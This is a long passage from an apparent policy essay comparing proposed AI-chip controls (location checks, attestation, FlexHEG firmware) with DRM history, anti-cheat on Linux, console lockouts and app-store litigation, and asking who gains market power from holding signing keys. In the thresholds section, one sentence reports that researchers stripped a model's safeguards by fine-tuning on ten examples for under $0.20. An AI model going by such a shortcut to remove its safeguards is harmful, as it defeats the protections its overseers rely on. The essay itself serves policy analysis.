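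Stallman's worst fear has not come true, since people can still install Linux on most PCs. In 2015 he wrote that TPMs had failed as a basis for DRM and were not dangerous, but by 2022 he thought the newer TPM 2.0 had made the threat real. Anderson's prediction has held up better and describes Linux gaming in 2026 quite accurately.

In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) proposed a compromise called "owner override". An owner sitting at the PC could make it report whatever measurements they chose. Owners could still use attestation to detect outside tampering, because an intruder could not use the override. But attestation would be useless for DRM, anti-cheat or limits on AI chips, which all have to restrict the owner. The industry did not adopt the idea.

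### A licence against locked devices

The free software movement also tried to use its licences to protect the right to run changed code. TiVo, an American company, sold video recorders that ran Linux. It published its changes to the code, as the licence required, but its recorders ran only software with TiVo's digital signature, so users could not run versions they had changed themselves.

The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, responded in June 2007 with version 3 of its General Public License (GPLv3). A company that sells a consumer device containing GPLv3 software must also supply whatever the buyer needs to install a changed version, including any keys. This requirement does not apply if nobody, including the maker, can replace the software.

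GPLv3's clause against locked hardware had less effect than its supporters hoped. Linux stayed on GPLv2, partly because its creator, Linus Torvalds, thought TiVo had done nothing wrong by locking its own hardware. GPLv3 also lets network operators refuse a device if the owner's changes harm the network or break its rules, so a game publisher could probably still turn away a player with a modified system.

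The clause would give buyers of AI chips little help, because it covers products that people normally use for personal, family or household purposes, which excludes data-centre servers. A manufacturer could therefore use GPLv3 code in a data-centre chip's controls and keep the signing keys to itself. If it put the same code into a gaming card, it would have to give buyers a way to replace the control.

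### Linux under Microsoft's signature

In 2011 Microsoft announced that PCs sold with Windows 8 would need secure boot switched on. Manufacturers would install Microsoft's keys, and Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer then at Red Hat, warned that the new PCs might be unable to start Linux. Microsoft later required manufacturers to let owners of ordinary PCs switch secure boot off or install their own keys. It forbade the off-switch on Windows tablets with ARM processors, and in 2015 it let makers of ordinary PCs decide whether to offer one.

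Linux distributors decided to work with Microsoft's keys. Microsoft signs a small program called shim, which contains the distributor's own key and uses it to check the rest of the start-up software. Owners can add their own key to shim by confirming the change at the machine. They can then run a modified kernel and still be protected against malicious start-up software.

The result was much better than Garrett had feared, but Linux users now depend on a competitor's decisions. In August 2024 Microsoft released a Windows update to block old, vulnerable start-up programs. The update also stopped Linux from starting on some PCs that had both systems installed, although Microsoft had meant to exclude them.

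An owner's key is useful only while the owner decides what the PC may run. If a game's server accepts only certain keys, the owner can still start a modified kernel but can't play the game on it. The option to turn off secure boot, which Microsoft required in 2011, also becomes less useful as more services require secure boot.

### Nvidia's signed firmware

Nvidia's graphics cards are the most direct precedent for AI chips. In the mid-2000s, volunteers began writing Nouveau, an independent open-source driver for these cards. Nvidia gave them little documentation, so they studied the cards to learn how they worked.

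Nvidia began to require its own signature on firmware for important parts of its graphics cards with the GeForce GTX 900 series, introduced in 2014. Developers of Nouveau, an independent driver, could no longer write replacements for that firmware. In 2016 Nvidia released signed firmware that let Nouveau use the cards' graphics functions, but not the firmware needed to manage power, so Nouveau could not raise the cards above their low starting speed. Owners who used Nouveau therefore got only a small fraction of the performance they had paid for.

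In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the kernel, for cards from 2018 onwards. Its newest data-centre chips work only with these open modules. Cards from 2018 onwards contain a processor that runs a large piece of Nvidia's firmware and handles much of the work that the driver used to do, including power management. Since Linux 6.7, released in January 2024, Nouveau has been able to use the same firmware and run these cards at full speed. The GTX 900 series and its immediate successors did not benefit.

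Anyone can now read and change the driver, but the firmware is still closed and the card accepts only Nvidia's version. Independent drivers became fast again because Nvidia supplied firmware they could use. A control on AI chips could also work with independent drivers if it stayed in the firmware and placed no conditions on the driver. But if a manufacturer locks a component without giving independent developers what they need to use it, their drivers could be slow for years, as Nouveau was.

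### Google's proposal for the web

In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have brought attestation to ordinary websites. A site could have requested from the visitor's browser a statement, signed by a party such as the maker of the device's operating system, that the device and software were genuine. The engineers wanted to help sites detect automated visitors, fake clicks on ads and cheating in browser games.

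Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the makers of several smaller browsers objected. A bank or news site could have used the statements to turn away anyone with an unusual browser or operating system, and a new browser would have needed approval before it could attract users.

The engineers had considered having browsers sometimes withhold the statement at random, to discourage sites from refusing everyone without one. If browsers withheld it 10% of the time, a site that required it would turn away one genuine visitor in ten. This safeguard would have suited advertisers, who mostly need statistics, but would have been much less useful to game developers, who have to decide about each player.

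Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower one for media inside Android apps. Rival browser makers could refuse to take part, which gave critics some leverage. Game players have no such ally, because one publisher usually decides who may connect to a game.

### Games that shut out Linux

Most Windows games can run on Linux through Proton, a compatibility layer from Valve, which runs the online shop Steam and makes the handheld Steam Deck. Proton translates a game's requests into ones Linux can handle, but it contains no Windows kernel, so an anti-cheat driver written for that kernel can't load. Easy Anti-Cheat and BattlEye have had versions that work with Proton since 2021, but each publisher chooses whether to allow them.

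| Game | What happened to Linux players | Date |
|---|---|---|
| League of Legends | Lost access when Riot required Vanguard | May 2024 |
| Grand Theft Auto Online | Lost access when Rockstar added BattlEye without allowing Linux | September 2024 |
| Apex Legends | Blocked by EA, which called Linux a route for cheats | October 2024 |
| Battlefield 6 | Excluded from launch | October 2025 |
| Rocket League | Kept access when Easy Anti-Cheat became compulsory | April 2026 |
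| For Honor | Lost access when Ubisoft tightened its anti-cheat | September 2026 |
| Fortnite | Gained access to a beta after years of refusal | December 2026 |

Ubisoft chose to drop Linux support for For Honor. The game used Easy Anti-Cheat with Linux support already switched on, according to Rudy (2026) in *Ubisoft blokuje For Honor na konsoli Steam Deck oraz systemie Linux*. Ubisoft said it could not meaningfully apply its new protections for ranked matches on Linux, but gave no details. Stogden (2026), in *For Honor Dropping Support for Linux*, reports that support would end on 10 September, including on the Steam Deck. Ubisoft left open the possibility of restoring it.

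Battlefield 6 requires secure boot and uses Javelin, EA's kernel-level anti-cheat. In *Battlefield 6's Javelin anti-cheat Secure Boot requirement could kill its Steam Deck*, Tom's Hardware expected both to keep the game off Linux, and PC Gamer described Linux players as "left out in the cold". Secure boot alone need not have excluded them, since the main Linux distributions support it. The larger obstacle was that Javelin had no Linux version.

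Epic's game Rocket League, by contrast, began requiring Easy Anti-Cheat for online play on PCs on 28 April 2026, but the announcement said Linux and Steam Deck players could keep playing (Rocket League, 2026). A stricter anti-cheat rule therefore doesn't have to exclude them, although cheating harms some games more than others.

Publishers have a real security concern, because a computer's owner can change the Linux kernel much more easily than the Windows one. They also have little money at stake. OpenNET's *Выпуск дистрибутива CachyOS 261122 с поддержкой Easy Anti Cheat 2* (2026) cites Valve figures showing that Linux's share of Steam users only recently passed 5%. A publisher may find it cheaper to lose some of those players than to maintain a separate defence for Linux.

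### Easy Anti-Cheat Linux v2

Epic had kept Fortnite off Linux because its Linux anti-cheat protected games less well than the Windows version. On 14 October 2026 it announced a replacement, Easy Anti-Cheat (EAC) Linux v2. The replacement uses security features already in Linux and monitoring programs that Epic wrote, rather than a kernel driver. Its background service runs only while a protected game is running.

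In return, Epic wants evidence about the whole system. Its announcement sets out most of the requirements, and *Epic Games переделывает античит и планирует обеспечить запуск Fortnite под линуксом* (2026), a Russian summary, gives the one in the last row:

| Requirement | Purpose | Effect on someone who changes the system |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and drivers signed with keys on Epic's list | Show that a known organisation built them | A home-built kernel or driver fails |
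| TPM 2.0 and measured boot | Give Epic a reliable record of the start-up | Some start-up programs need extra settings |
| Secure boot using only keys on the list | Keep cheats from starting before Linux | The owner's own key fails |
| A hardware barrier around memory, except on handhelds | Stop plug-in devices from reading the game | The owner may have to change firmware and kernel settings |
| Kernel lockdown | Stop even the PC's administrator from altering the running kernel | Some tools for developers stop working |
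| No switching kernels without a full restart | Keep the start-up record accurate | Changing kernels takes longer |

The rules apply only when a protected game starts. If a PC doesn't meet them, the player gets an error message rather than a ban, according to *Epic Games Wants Linux Gamers. It's Rebuilding EAC For Fortnite* (Rudra, 2026). Players can also keep a separate entry in the start-up menu for protected games and use their own keys the rest of the time. This is much gentler than the policy for Destiny 2. Bungie, the game's developer, has threatened to ban people who get around its block on Linux.

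People disagree about how well the new system will resist determined cheaters.

Epic holds the list of approved keys for now. It says it wants to make the list open source and would welcome additions from the community. Outsiders could then see which distributions Epic accepts and propose others, and an unfair refusal would be harder to hide. But Epic would still decide which list its servers use, so adding a key to a copy of the list would not let anyone into Fortnite.

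Large distributions had a head start because they already signed their kernels. OpenNET's *Тестирование Epic Games Launcher для Linux* (2026) names nine that met the requirement for signed start-up software in October: Ubuntu, Fedora, Bazzite, Bluefin, Debian, openSUSE, SUSE, Rocky Linux and AlmaLinux. By the time Fortnite's Linux beta opened on 2 December, Epic had successfully tested Ubuntu, Fedora, Bazzite, CachyOS and Omarchy, according to Epic Online Services' *EAC Linux v2 Brings Fortnite to Linux in Beta* (2026). Other distributions should work if Epic recognises their keys and the player sets up the PC correctly.

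The Steam Deck, the best-known Linux gaming device, lacks the secure boot features that Epic requires. For it to qualify, Valve would have to add them and sign its operating system, or help Epic find another method. Linux players also can't enter Fortnite tournaments, which have stricter rules.

Epic describes a better long-term solution, in which the operating system would isolate the game so that nobody could tamper with it and the game company could not reach the player's other data. In principle, the player could then freely change the rest of the system. Epic says attempts to build this, including some based on virtual machines, have not caught on.

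### Two kernels on one PC

CachyOS is a Linux distribution whose users like to customise their systems. It is the most popular distribution on ProtonDB, a site where players report how well games run, with 21.1% of the Linux gamers counted there. To meet the new rules, its November 2026 release added a second kernel for EAC, signed with a key that Epic has approved. Users choose between the two kernels when the PC starts (Wallen, *CachyOS Solves the Anti-Cheat Problem*), and the ordinary one remains available for everything else.

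The second kernel does not accept drivers that users compile on their own machines, a common way to add hardware support to Linux. CachyOS therefore had to build and package several drivers for it, including Nvidia's graphics drivers and one for a family of network adapters. Someone who depends on a less common driver may have to do without it while playing. Linuxiac's *CachyOS November 2026 Release Adds Easy Anti-Cheat Support, Recovery Tool* (2026) says the kernel doesn't guarantee that every game with EAC will work.

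This arrangement lets users run their own software and play the game, but not at the same time. It works for a game because restarting a PC takes a minute or two. It would work much less well for an AI cluster if an approved job ran for weeks and researchers needed their own software on the same machines.

EA is moving more slowly. *Apex Legends Is Switching to EA Javelin Anticheat on September 29th* (Fluxflashor) reports EA's announcement that the game would switch from EAC to Javelin on 29 September 2026. The game had already been closed to Linux for almost two years. In early December, an EA job advertisement for a senior manager listed moving Javelin to SteamOS, Valve's version of Linux, among the duties. *EA met SteamOS dans le viseur de son Javelin Anticheat* (Rémi B., 2026) notes that EA describes this support as under study, while work on Windows for ARM processors has begun. The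 advertisement is weak evidence of a future product, but it suggests that EA no longer rules out supporting Linux.

### What approved software would mean for AI developers

The effect of chip controls on open-source developers would depend mostly on how much software a regulator had to approve. No government has yet required approved software on AI chips, so the ratings below are inferences from the designs and the precedents above.

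| Control | What must stay unmodified | Likely burden on open-source developers |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The firmware that signs the reply | Small, because Nvidia's chips already require signed firmware |
| Compute meter | The meter and its firmware | Small, if it counts all work in the same way |
| Usage licence | The part that checks the licence | Depends on the conditions attached to the licence |
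| Workload attestation | The firmware, and possibly the driver, libraries and job | Potentially large |

Workload attestation could cause trouble for independent drivers. Nvidia's attestation service for the H100 compares a chip's measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for its own drivers and firmware, so independent drivers have no matching values. If a regulator adopted those values unchanged, a cluster using an independent driver would fail the check, even if the driver were safer or faster. The driver's developers would need approval for each new version, including urgent security fixes.

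Compilers, which turn a developer's code into instructions for the chip, raise a similar difficulty. Two compilers can produce different instructions from the same code, and researchers often write their own low-level routines to make their programs run faster. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2022, rearranged a central calculation in language models so that chips spent less time moving data, and developers around the world adopted it. A list of approved workloads drawn up before then would not have included it, and the team might have had to apply for approval before testing it at scale.

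Software approval would be especially burdensome for university clusters. A company may train one model with one controlled set of software, whereas a university cluster may serve hundreds of researchers who change their code every day. Few universities could spare staff to register each version. A rule that required approved firmware and a record of only the total computation would affect them much less.

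Open-weight developers publish a model's trained weights so that others can run and adapt it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that chip controls could help these developers, because governments could put safeguards on the hardware instead of restricting publication. Its proposals include attested logs of training runs and a cap on the computation available to jobs without attestation. Gomes is particularly concerned about poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries have AI chips in their regions, so developers elsewhere often rely on smaller open-weight models that run on ordinary servers.

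The argument is strongest if governments would otherwise ban publishing weights. If they would have left open-weight models alone, the chip controls would be a new burden. A list of approved models would also be unmanageable, since Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

### How thresholds reduce the burden

A rule that covers only large jobs on data-centre chips would spare most hobbyists and students. Tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed open-weight models on home computers, which the rule would not cover.

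A computation threshold could protect most universities as well. A cluster of 64 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about five years running nonstop at full speed to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission also treats a lower figure, 10²³, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the same cluster could reach that in 18 days. A regulator that chose the lower figure would bring many academic projects under the rule.

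The distinction between AI chips and gaming chips is not always reliable. In 2023, American export rules stopped Nvidia from selling the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, in China because it exceeded their performance limits. A law on chip controls that used the same limits could come to cover home PCs as gaming cards improved. Lawmakers could prevent this by explicitly exempting consumer cards, though people could still connect large numbers of them.

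Thresholds also leave some dangerous work uncontrolled. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it further on ten examples, for less than $0.20. No threshold that spared ordinary users would catch a job that small. To catch it, a regulator would have to examine nearly everything people did with AI chips, and open-source developers would lose the protection the threshold gave them.

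### Readable code and the right to change it

FlexHEG's designers have tried to answer the objection that chip controls would be secret and unaccountable. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes making the whole design open source, so owners could compile the guarantee processor's firmware themselves from the public code. The device would send nothing out without the owner's permission and could work without an internet connection.

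This is a substantial improvement on Clipper and Nvidia's closed firmware, but a buyer would still need a way to confirm that the chip they received matched the published design.

The owner still couldn't install a changed version. The processor would accept new firmware only if a set number of authorised parties had signed it, for example five out of seven governments. Suppose a university found a fault that slowed its chips and wrote a correction. It could publish the correction for everyone to inspect, but couldn't use it until five governments had signed it. Similarly, TiVo's customers had the source code but couldn't run their own version on the recorder.

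Owners might also have to accept changes they did not want. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless its owner updated it regularly, perhaps every three months. To keep governments from using this to impose ever stricter rules, they propose always letting owners return to a basic version that the authorities had permanently approved. This version might limit only how many chips could work together. That would protect owners from new restrictions, but they would still have to run firmware that someone else controlled.

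Some loss of freedom is unavoidable, because a control that the chip's owner could rewrite would not bind the owner. The designers can still choose how much freedom is lost. Under the basic rule on cluster size, the guarantee processor would not need to check which driver, compiler or model the owner was using, so a university could change all of them without asking permission. If the rule instead required proof that a developer had used approved training methods, the restriction could spread from the guarantee processor to most of the software on the cluster.

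## Who gains market power from holding the keys?

If a device runs only approved software, whoever approves the software can block a competitor as easily as an attacker. For example, a phone maker might sign apps to keep out malware. A rival's app needs the same signature, so the phone maker can refuse it, charge for approving it, or approve it only in some countries. The phone checks only who signed the app, so it blocks a rival's unsigned app just as it blocks malware. A control that a company or government introduced for security can therefore give the key holder power over prices and competitors.

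Companies that hold the keys have the most market power when customers can't easily switch to another device. Companies have used this power on game consoles, DVDs and phones, and courts have only sometimes stopped them.

### Lockout chips in game consoles

Nintendo put a lockout chip in the NES console it launched in the United States in 1985. Each approved cartridge contained a matching chip, and the console would not run a game without one. Nintendo said it wanted to keep out poor-quality games, but the chip also let it dictate terms to publishers. Nintendo's licence limited Atari Games to five new NES games a year, barred it from releasing them on other consoles for two years, and made Nintendo the manufacturer of every cartridge.

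Atari Games built its own version of the chip's program. Its lawyers had obtained a copy of Nintendo's code from the US Copyright Office by falsely saying they needed it for a lawsuit. In *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit accepted that studying a rival's program can be lawful, but ruled against Atari Games because of how it got the code.

A few weeks later, Accolade won a similar case against Sega. Sega's licence would have made Sega the only manufacturer of Accolade's games, so Accolade studied Sega's console and some licensed games to learn how to make compatible games itself. The Ninth Circuit held that copying a program to study it is fair use if a company has a legitimate reason and no other way to learn how to make a compatible product.

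The *Sega* ruling would help competitors much less against a modern lock. Sega's console checked for a short code that a competitor could learn by studying licensed games. Current consoles check for a digital signature, and the secret key needed to produce it never leaves the manufacturer. A competitor could lawfully study the whole console and still be unable to sign a game. AI chips check signatures on their firmware in the same way, so a right to study the chips would not be enough to let competitors make firmware that runs on them.

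### Region codes and the DVD licence

DVD encryption gave film studios a way to divide the world into separate markets. The studios assigned discs to six main regions so they could release a film at different times and prices in each. Manufacturers got the decryption keys under a licence that required their players to reject discs from other regions. An American who moved to France could own lawfully bought DVDs that a French player would not play.

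Region codes depended on the same keys as the copy protection, though they did nothing to stop copying. Shops in Australia and Britain weakened the codes by openly selling players that ignored them. In 2005, the High Court of Australia ruled that Sony could not use anti-circumvention law against a man who sold chips that let PlayStations run games from other regions. When Australia strengthened that law in 2006, it excluded region controls on films and games from its protection.

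The DVD licence also limited the kinds of player that companies could invent. The DVD Copy Control Association, which represents studios, electronics makers and computer companies, sued Kaleidescape in 2004 for selling home servers that stored copies of a customer's own discs. In 2012 a judge ordered Kaleidescape to stop selling them, and the two sides settled in 2014. Established companies could use the DVD's keys together against a newcomer, even though no single company held them.

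### Apple's signature on every app

iPhones normally run only apps that Apple approves, so Apple has been able to require most apps that sell digital goods to use its payment system and pay a 15% or 30% commission. In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment option to Fortnite. Apple removed the game, and Epic sued.

Epic lost most of its case against Apple. Fortune (2024) reports that a 2023 appeals court ruling, which the Supreme Court left in place, found no antitrust violation in Apple's business model. But Apple had broken California's unfair competition law by limiting what developers could tell customers about cheaper ways to pay.

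Apple then let developers link to their own websites but charged 12% or 27% on the resulting sales. According to MacRumors (2026), payment processors' fees left developers with little or no saving. On a $10 purchase, for example, Apple's ordinary 30% commission was $3. A developer using a link would pay Apple $2.70 and perhaps 30 cents to a payment company, for the same total.

In April 2025 the trial judge held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging for links. Fortnite returned to American iPhones the next month, after almost five years away. *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (Bloomberg Government, December 2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but told the judge to reconsider the commission. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that Apple may recover only costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for coordinating the links.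 Apple has since proposed commissions of 5% to 15%, according to *Epic Games presses Apple on 'linked-out' fees* (Wilts, 2026).

The Supreme Court has agreed to decide only whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order. It will hear the case in January 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Supreme Court won't hear Apple & Epic's case until January 2027* (2026). Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026) reports that Epic's supporters include 32 states, Spotify and Microsoft. For now, American developers can use links without paying Apple a commission, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

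After six years of litigation, Epic and Apple are arguing about what Apple may charge for purchases made through links in apps, and Apple still decides which apps American iPhones can run. Google fared worse in a separate case, even though Android already allowed other app stores. A jury found that Google had monopolised Android app distribution and billing, partly through its deals with phone makers and developers. American antitrust law may therefore offer rivals little help against a company that builds a closed system and keeps it closed.

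The European Union went further and passed a law, the Digital Markets Act, which since March 2024 has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones. But Apple still checks and signs every app, including those from rival stores. In July 2024 it twice rejected Epic's store, partly because the install button looked too much like Apple's, a complaint with no obvious connection to malware. It then approved the store.

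Apple also charged some developers €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. A free app with three million such installations would have cost its developer €1 million a year. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could direct customers to other offers. Apple appealed and announced new terms that replaced the installation fee with a 5% commission. Setapp, one of the first rival stores, closed its iPhone service in February 2026 and blamed Apple's complicated and changing terms. The EU's law has broken Apple's monopoly on app stores, but competing with Apple remains difficult as long as it controls the signature and the terms.

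### Anti-cheat and the Steam Machine

Microsoft benefits when game studios' anti-cheat software keeps games off Linux. In *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil* ("Anti-cheat is the best wall anyone has ever built around Windows"), a Czech essay, Homola (2026) argues that the studios are protecting Microsoft from Valve. In June 2026, Valve began selling the Steam Machine, a living-room PC that runs Valve's version of Linux and starts at $1,049. Many of the biggest online games don't run on it or on other Linux PCs because of their anti-cheat software.

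Homola cites a community project that tracks 1,167 games with anti-cheat. On Linux, 640 of them did not work and developers had explicitly refused to support another 53, together 59% of the list. Most games have no anti-cheat, so the share of all games that the Steam Machine can't run is smaller than that. But the missing games matter disproportionately, because people often buy a gaming PC to play one or two online games with their friends.

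Homola considers Linux support mainly a business decision for games that use Easy Anti-Cheat or BattlEye, because the technical work may be only a few clicks and an email. But the studio behind Apex Legends reported that the share of matches with a cheater fell by a third after it blocked Linux. It acknowledged that another new protection had helped.

There is no good estimate of how many people stay on Windows because of anti-cheat. Linux's share of Steam users has grown despite it, and Fortnite's Linux beta removed one of Homola's main examples two months after he wrote. Still, the studios' separate decisions about cheating have together made it harder to sell a rival to Windows, which benefits Microsoft even if it planned none of this. A requirement for attested AI chips could similarly favour whichever maker's chips regulators learned to check first.

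### Nvidia's position

Nvidia already has a large share of the market, but estimates vary with what analysts count. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, puts Nvidia's share of AI accelerator sales at about 90%, its profit margin at 75% and the price of its high-end chips at around $30,000. Voronoi puts Nvidia's share at 65.5% for the last quarter of 2025, measured by the computing power of chips shipped.

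Most of this gap comes from Google and Amazon, which design AI chips largely for their own data centres. Without them, Nvidia's share in Voronoi's figures rises to 89%. Epoch AI found that Google had more AI computing power than any other large cloud company at the end of 2025, mostly from its own chips. Nvidia therefore has much less power over Google than over a small cloud company that has to buy Nvidia's chips.

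Nvidia has used a software licence to separate data-centre customers from gamers before. Around the end of 2017, it changed the terms for the driver software that its GeForce and Titan gaming cards need. A new clause, headed "No Datacenter Deployment", barred use of the software in data centres except for blockchain work (The Register, 2018). A top GeForce card then cost about $700, while Nvidia's V100 data-centre processor cost nearly $10,000 (Morris, 2018).

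Nvidia's interest in protecting sales of the expensive processors explains the clause better than the reason it gave, which was that it had not designed the gaming cards for data centres, as DatacenterDynamics reports. That reason may be true, but it does not easily explain the exception for blockchain, because mining also runs cards continuously in large numbers. The clause was difficult to enforce, partly because Nvidia could not see where most cards were and, as Lambda's *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* points out, the licence did not define a data centre. A chip that reported its location would remove much of that difficulty for Nvidia.

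Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States gives it more information about its customers. Nvidia also announced a team that will assess the national security risk of its products, services and customers and report to the chief executive, according to Voltgrid News. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that a new compliance chief will answer to both the chief executive and the board.

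This puts the seller in charge of much of the checking. Customers' machines send their readings to a portal that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia has also invested in several neoclouds, including CoreWeave and Nebius, and a cloud company that competes with one of them might reasonably worry about who at Nvidia can see how many chips it has and how well they are working. There is no evidence that Nvidia has misused the data.

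### Would Nvidia welcome regulation?

A dominant company can gain from a costly rule if its rivals find the cost harder to bear. In *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, porby (2023) predicted that Nvidia would probably accept even onerous rules on AI chips for this reason. It might also press regulators for more difficult checks to keep smaller makers out.

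The argument depends on fixed costs, which a large company can spread over more chips. CSIS reports estimates of up to $1 million for a firmware update that enables location checks, and up to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of servers. At those upper figures, a maker's costs in the first year would be:

| Chips sold | Cost per chip if the maker runs its own servers | Cost per chip if a public body runs the servers |
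|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $13.50 | $1 |
| 5,000 | $2,700 | $200 |

Running its own network would cost the smaller maker 9% of the price of a $30,000 chip, while the expense would be negligible for the larger one. But even $13.5 million is small compared with the more than $500 million that CSIS says it costs to design an advanced AI chip, so location checks alone would probably not keep out many of the roughly 150 companies now developing AI chips. A guarantee processor that took years to design and certify could be a bigger obstacle.

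So far the industry has not behaved as porby predicted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act. It called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips (SIA 2026). The SIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress to evaluate the technology with industry and the government's standards agency, NIST, before requiring anything.

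Nvidia may have been less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said its representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia's interest in selling chips may explain these facts more simply than a plot to exclude rivals would. The company makes most of its money from chip sales, so it has good reason to resist a rule that might slow them. Once some rule looks likely, it has reason to want its own tool to become the accepted way of complying. Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement three days before Huang testified to the Senate. The timing suggests this second motive, but Nvidia may also have wanted to reassure senators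 about smuggling.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would be verified before the chip could connect. Whoever issued the licences would have more power than someone who could only locate a customer's chips, because the issuer could stop the customer's business.

### Buyers who go elsewhere

CSIS warns that controls could also weaken American chipmakers by sending their customers to other suppliers. It thinks companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit even if their technology is no better. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate would raise doubts about American chips that a company's own location checks would not.

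Supporters of the bill predict the opposite. Its lead sponsors said in a letter that checks would let American companies sell with "greater peace of mind and open new markets" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). Six companies made a similar case to Congress, expecting faster export approvals and larger deals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

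China shows how quickly a market can change suppliers. Huang told AP that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) reports figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026, when Nvidia's share was 34% and Huawei's was 28%. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% in a year to 678,000 chips, while nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks shipped more than before.

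This is poor evidence that buyers reject tracking. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) attributes the fall to American export limits and stronger local competitors.

Buyers outside China have fewer alternatives for now. Huawei shipped only about 3% of the computing power in Voronoi's figures. A government that worried about American control might also worry about Chinese control. Over a longer period, both risks could come true, with controls strengthening Nvidia among buyers who need American approval and Huawei among those who can do without it.

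### Who should hold the keys?

Five remedies could limit the key holder's power. Companies and governments have tried most of them, or something close, in DRM:

| Remedy | Closest precedent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties share control | The DVD Copy Control Association | No single company was in charge, but members acted together against Kaleidescape |
| A public body holds the keys | None in DRM; the Clipper chip is closest | Hardly any private customers bought it |
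| Open standards | Encrypted Media Extensions, a 2017 web standard for playing protected video | Browsers share one interface but still need a company's closed component |
| The verifier is separate from the seller | UltraViolet, a shared library of film purchases | Customers could use several shops, but Apple and Disney stayed out and it closed in 2019 |
| Limits on secondary use | Australia's 2006 exclusion of region controls | Sellers could not use anti-circumvention law to protect divided markets for films and games |

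How well shared control works depends on who the members are. If the largest chip makers ran the body, they could approve one another's firmware promptly and delay a start-up's, so buyers, universities and small manufacturers would need votes as well. Choosing how many signatures to require also involves a trade-off. If five of seven members must sign, no four can impose a change, but any three can block one, including an urgent security fix.

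A public body that held the keys would have no chips to sell, so it would have less reason to exclude a new manufacturer. It would still have political interests. A buyer in Malaysia might trust the US Commerce Department even less than it trusts Nvidia, since Nvidia at least wants to keep its customers.

CSIS recommends a review led by NIST before any mandate, and an open standard would let a small manufacturer build a compatible control without inventing its own. But publishing the standard is not enough if one company still decides whose products are approved. The developer Samuel Maddock ran into this problem in 2019, when he wanted his small open-source browser to play protected video. The web standard was public, but he also needed Google's decryption component, and Google refused his request after four months. Epic's promise to open its list of approved Linux keys has the same limitation,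 because Epic would still decide which keys to approve.

Separating the verifier from the seller would address Nvidia's conflict of interest most directly. Nvidia would vouch that a chip was genuine, and an independent body would measure the chip's location and report it to the regulator. One network of servers could check every manufacturer's chips, which would also remove most of the small maker's extra cost. UltraViolet's failure suggests that a neutral service needs the largest companies to take part. A government could require the largest AI chip makers to do so, whereas UltraViolet had to persuade Apple and Disney.

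Limits on secondary use are the cheapest remedy because they need no new hardware. Sony BMG's 2007 settlement with the FTC barred the company from using information that the DRM on its discs had collected about what customers listened to. A rule for AI chips could similarly forbid a manufacturer to use location data for pricing, sales or enforcing its own licence terms. It could also cap the price of verification at its cost, as the Ninth Circuit did for Apple's links. Outsiders would struggle to detect breaches if the manufacturer kept the data on its own servers, so the rule would be much easier to enforce if an independent verifier held the data.

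## Where does the comparison fail?

The history of consumer devices makes controls on AI chips look too weak in some respects and too strong in others. Nobody can copy computing power the way they copy a film, and anyone training a large model needs thousands of chips. But console makers mostly faced hobbyists and small criminal businesses, whereas a government may try to defeat an export control. Someone who can't defeat a chip's control may also be able to rent chips abroad or buy them from a rival manufacturer.

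### One chip does the work of one chip

A single leaked copy of a film can supply everyone who wants it, as Biddle and colleagues argued in 2002. But a smuggler who gets one AI chip past a control gains only that chip's computing power. To get the computing power of 10,000 chips, the smuggler has to divert 10,000 chips or defeat the control on each one, and then house and power them all.

This advantage doesn't extend to what the chips produce. A trained model is a set of files, so a developer who completes one forbidden training run can copy the model and run it on any suitable hardware, including lawfully bought chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes protecting model weights from theft among the measures that governments need to start on early.

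### Large sites

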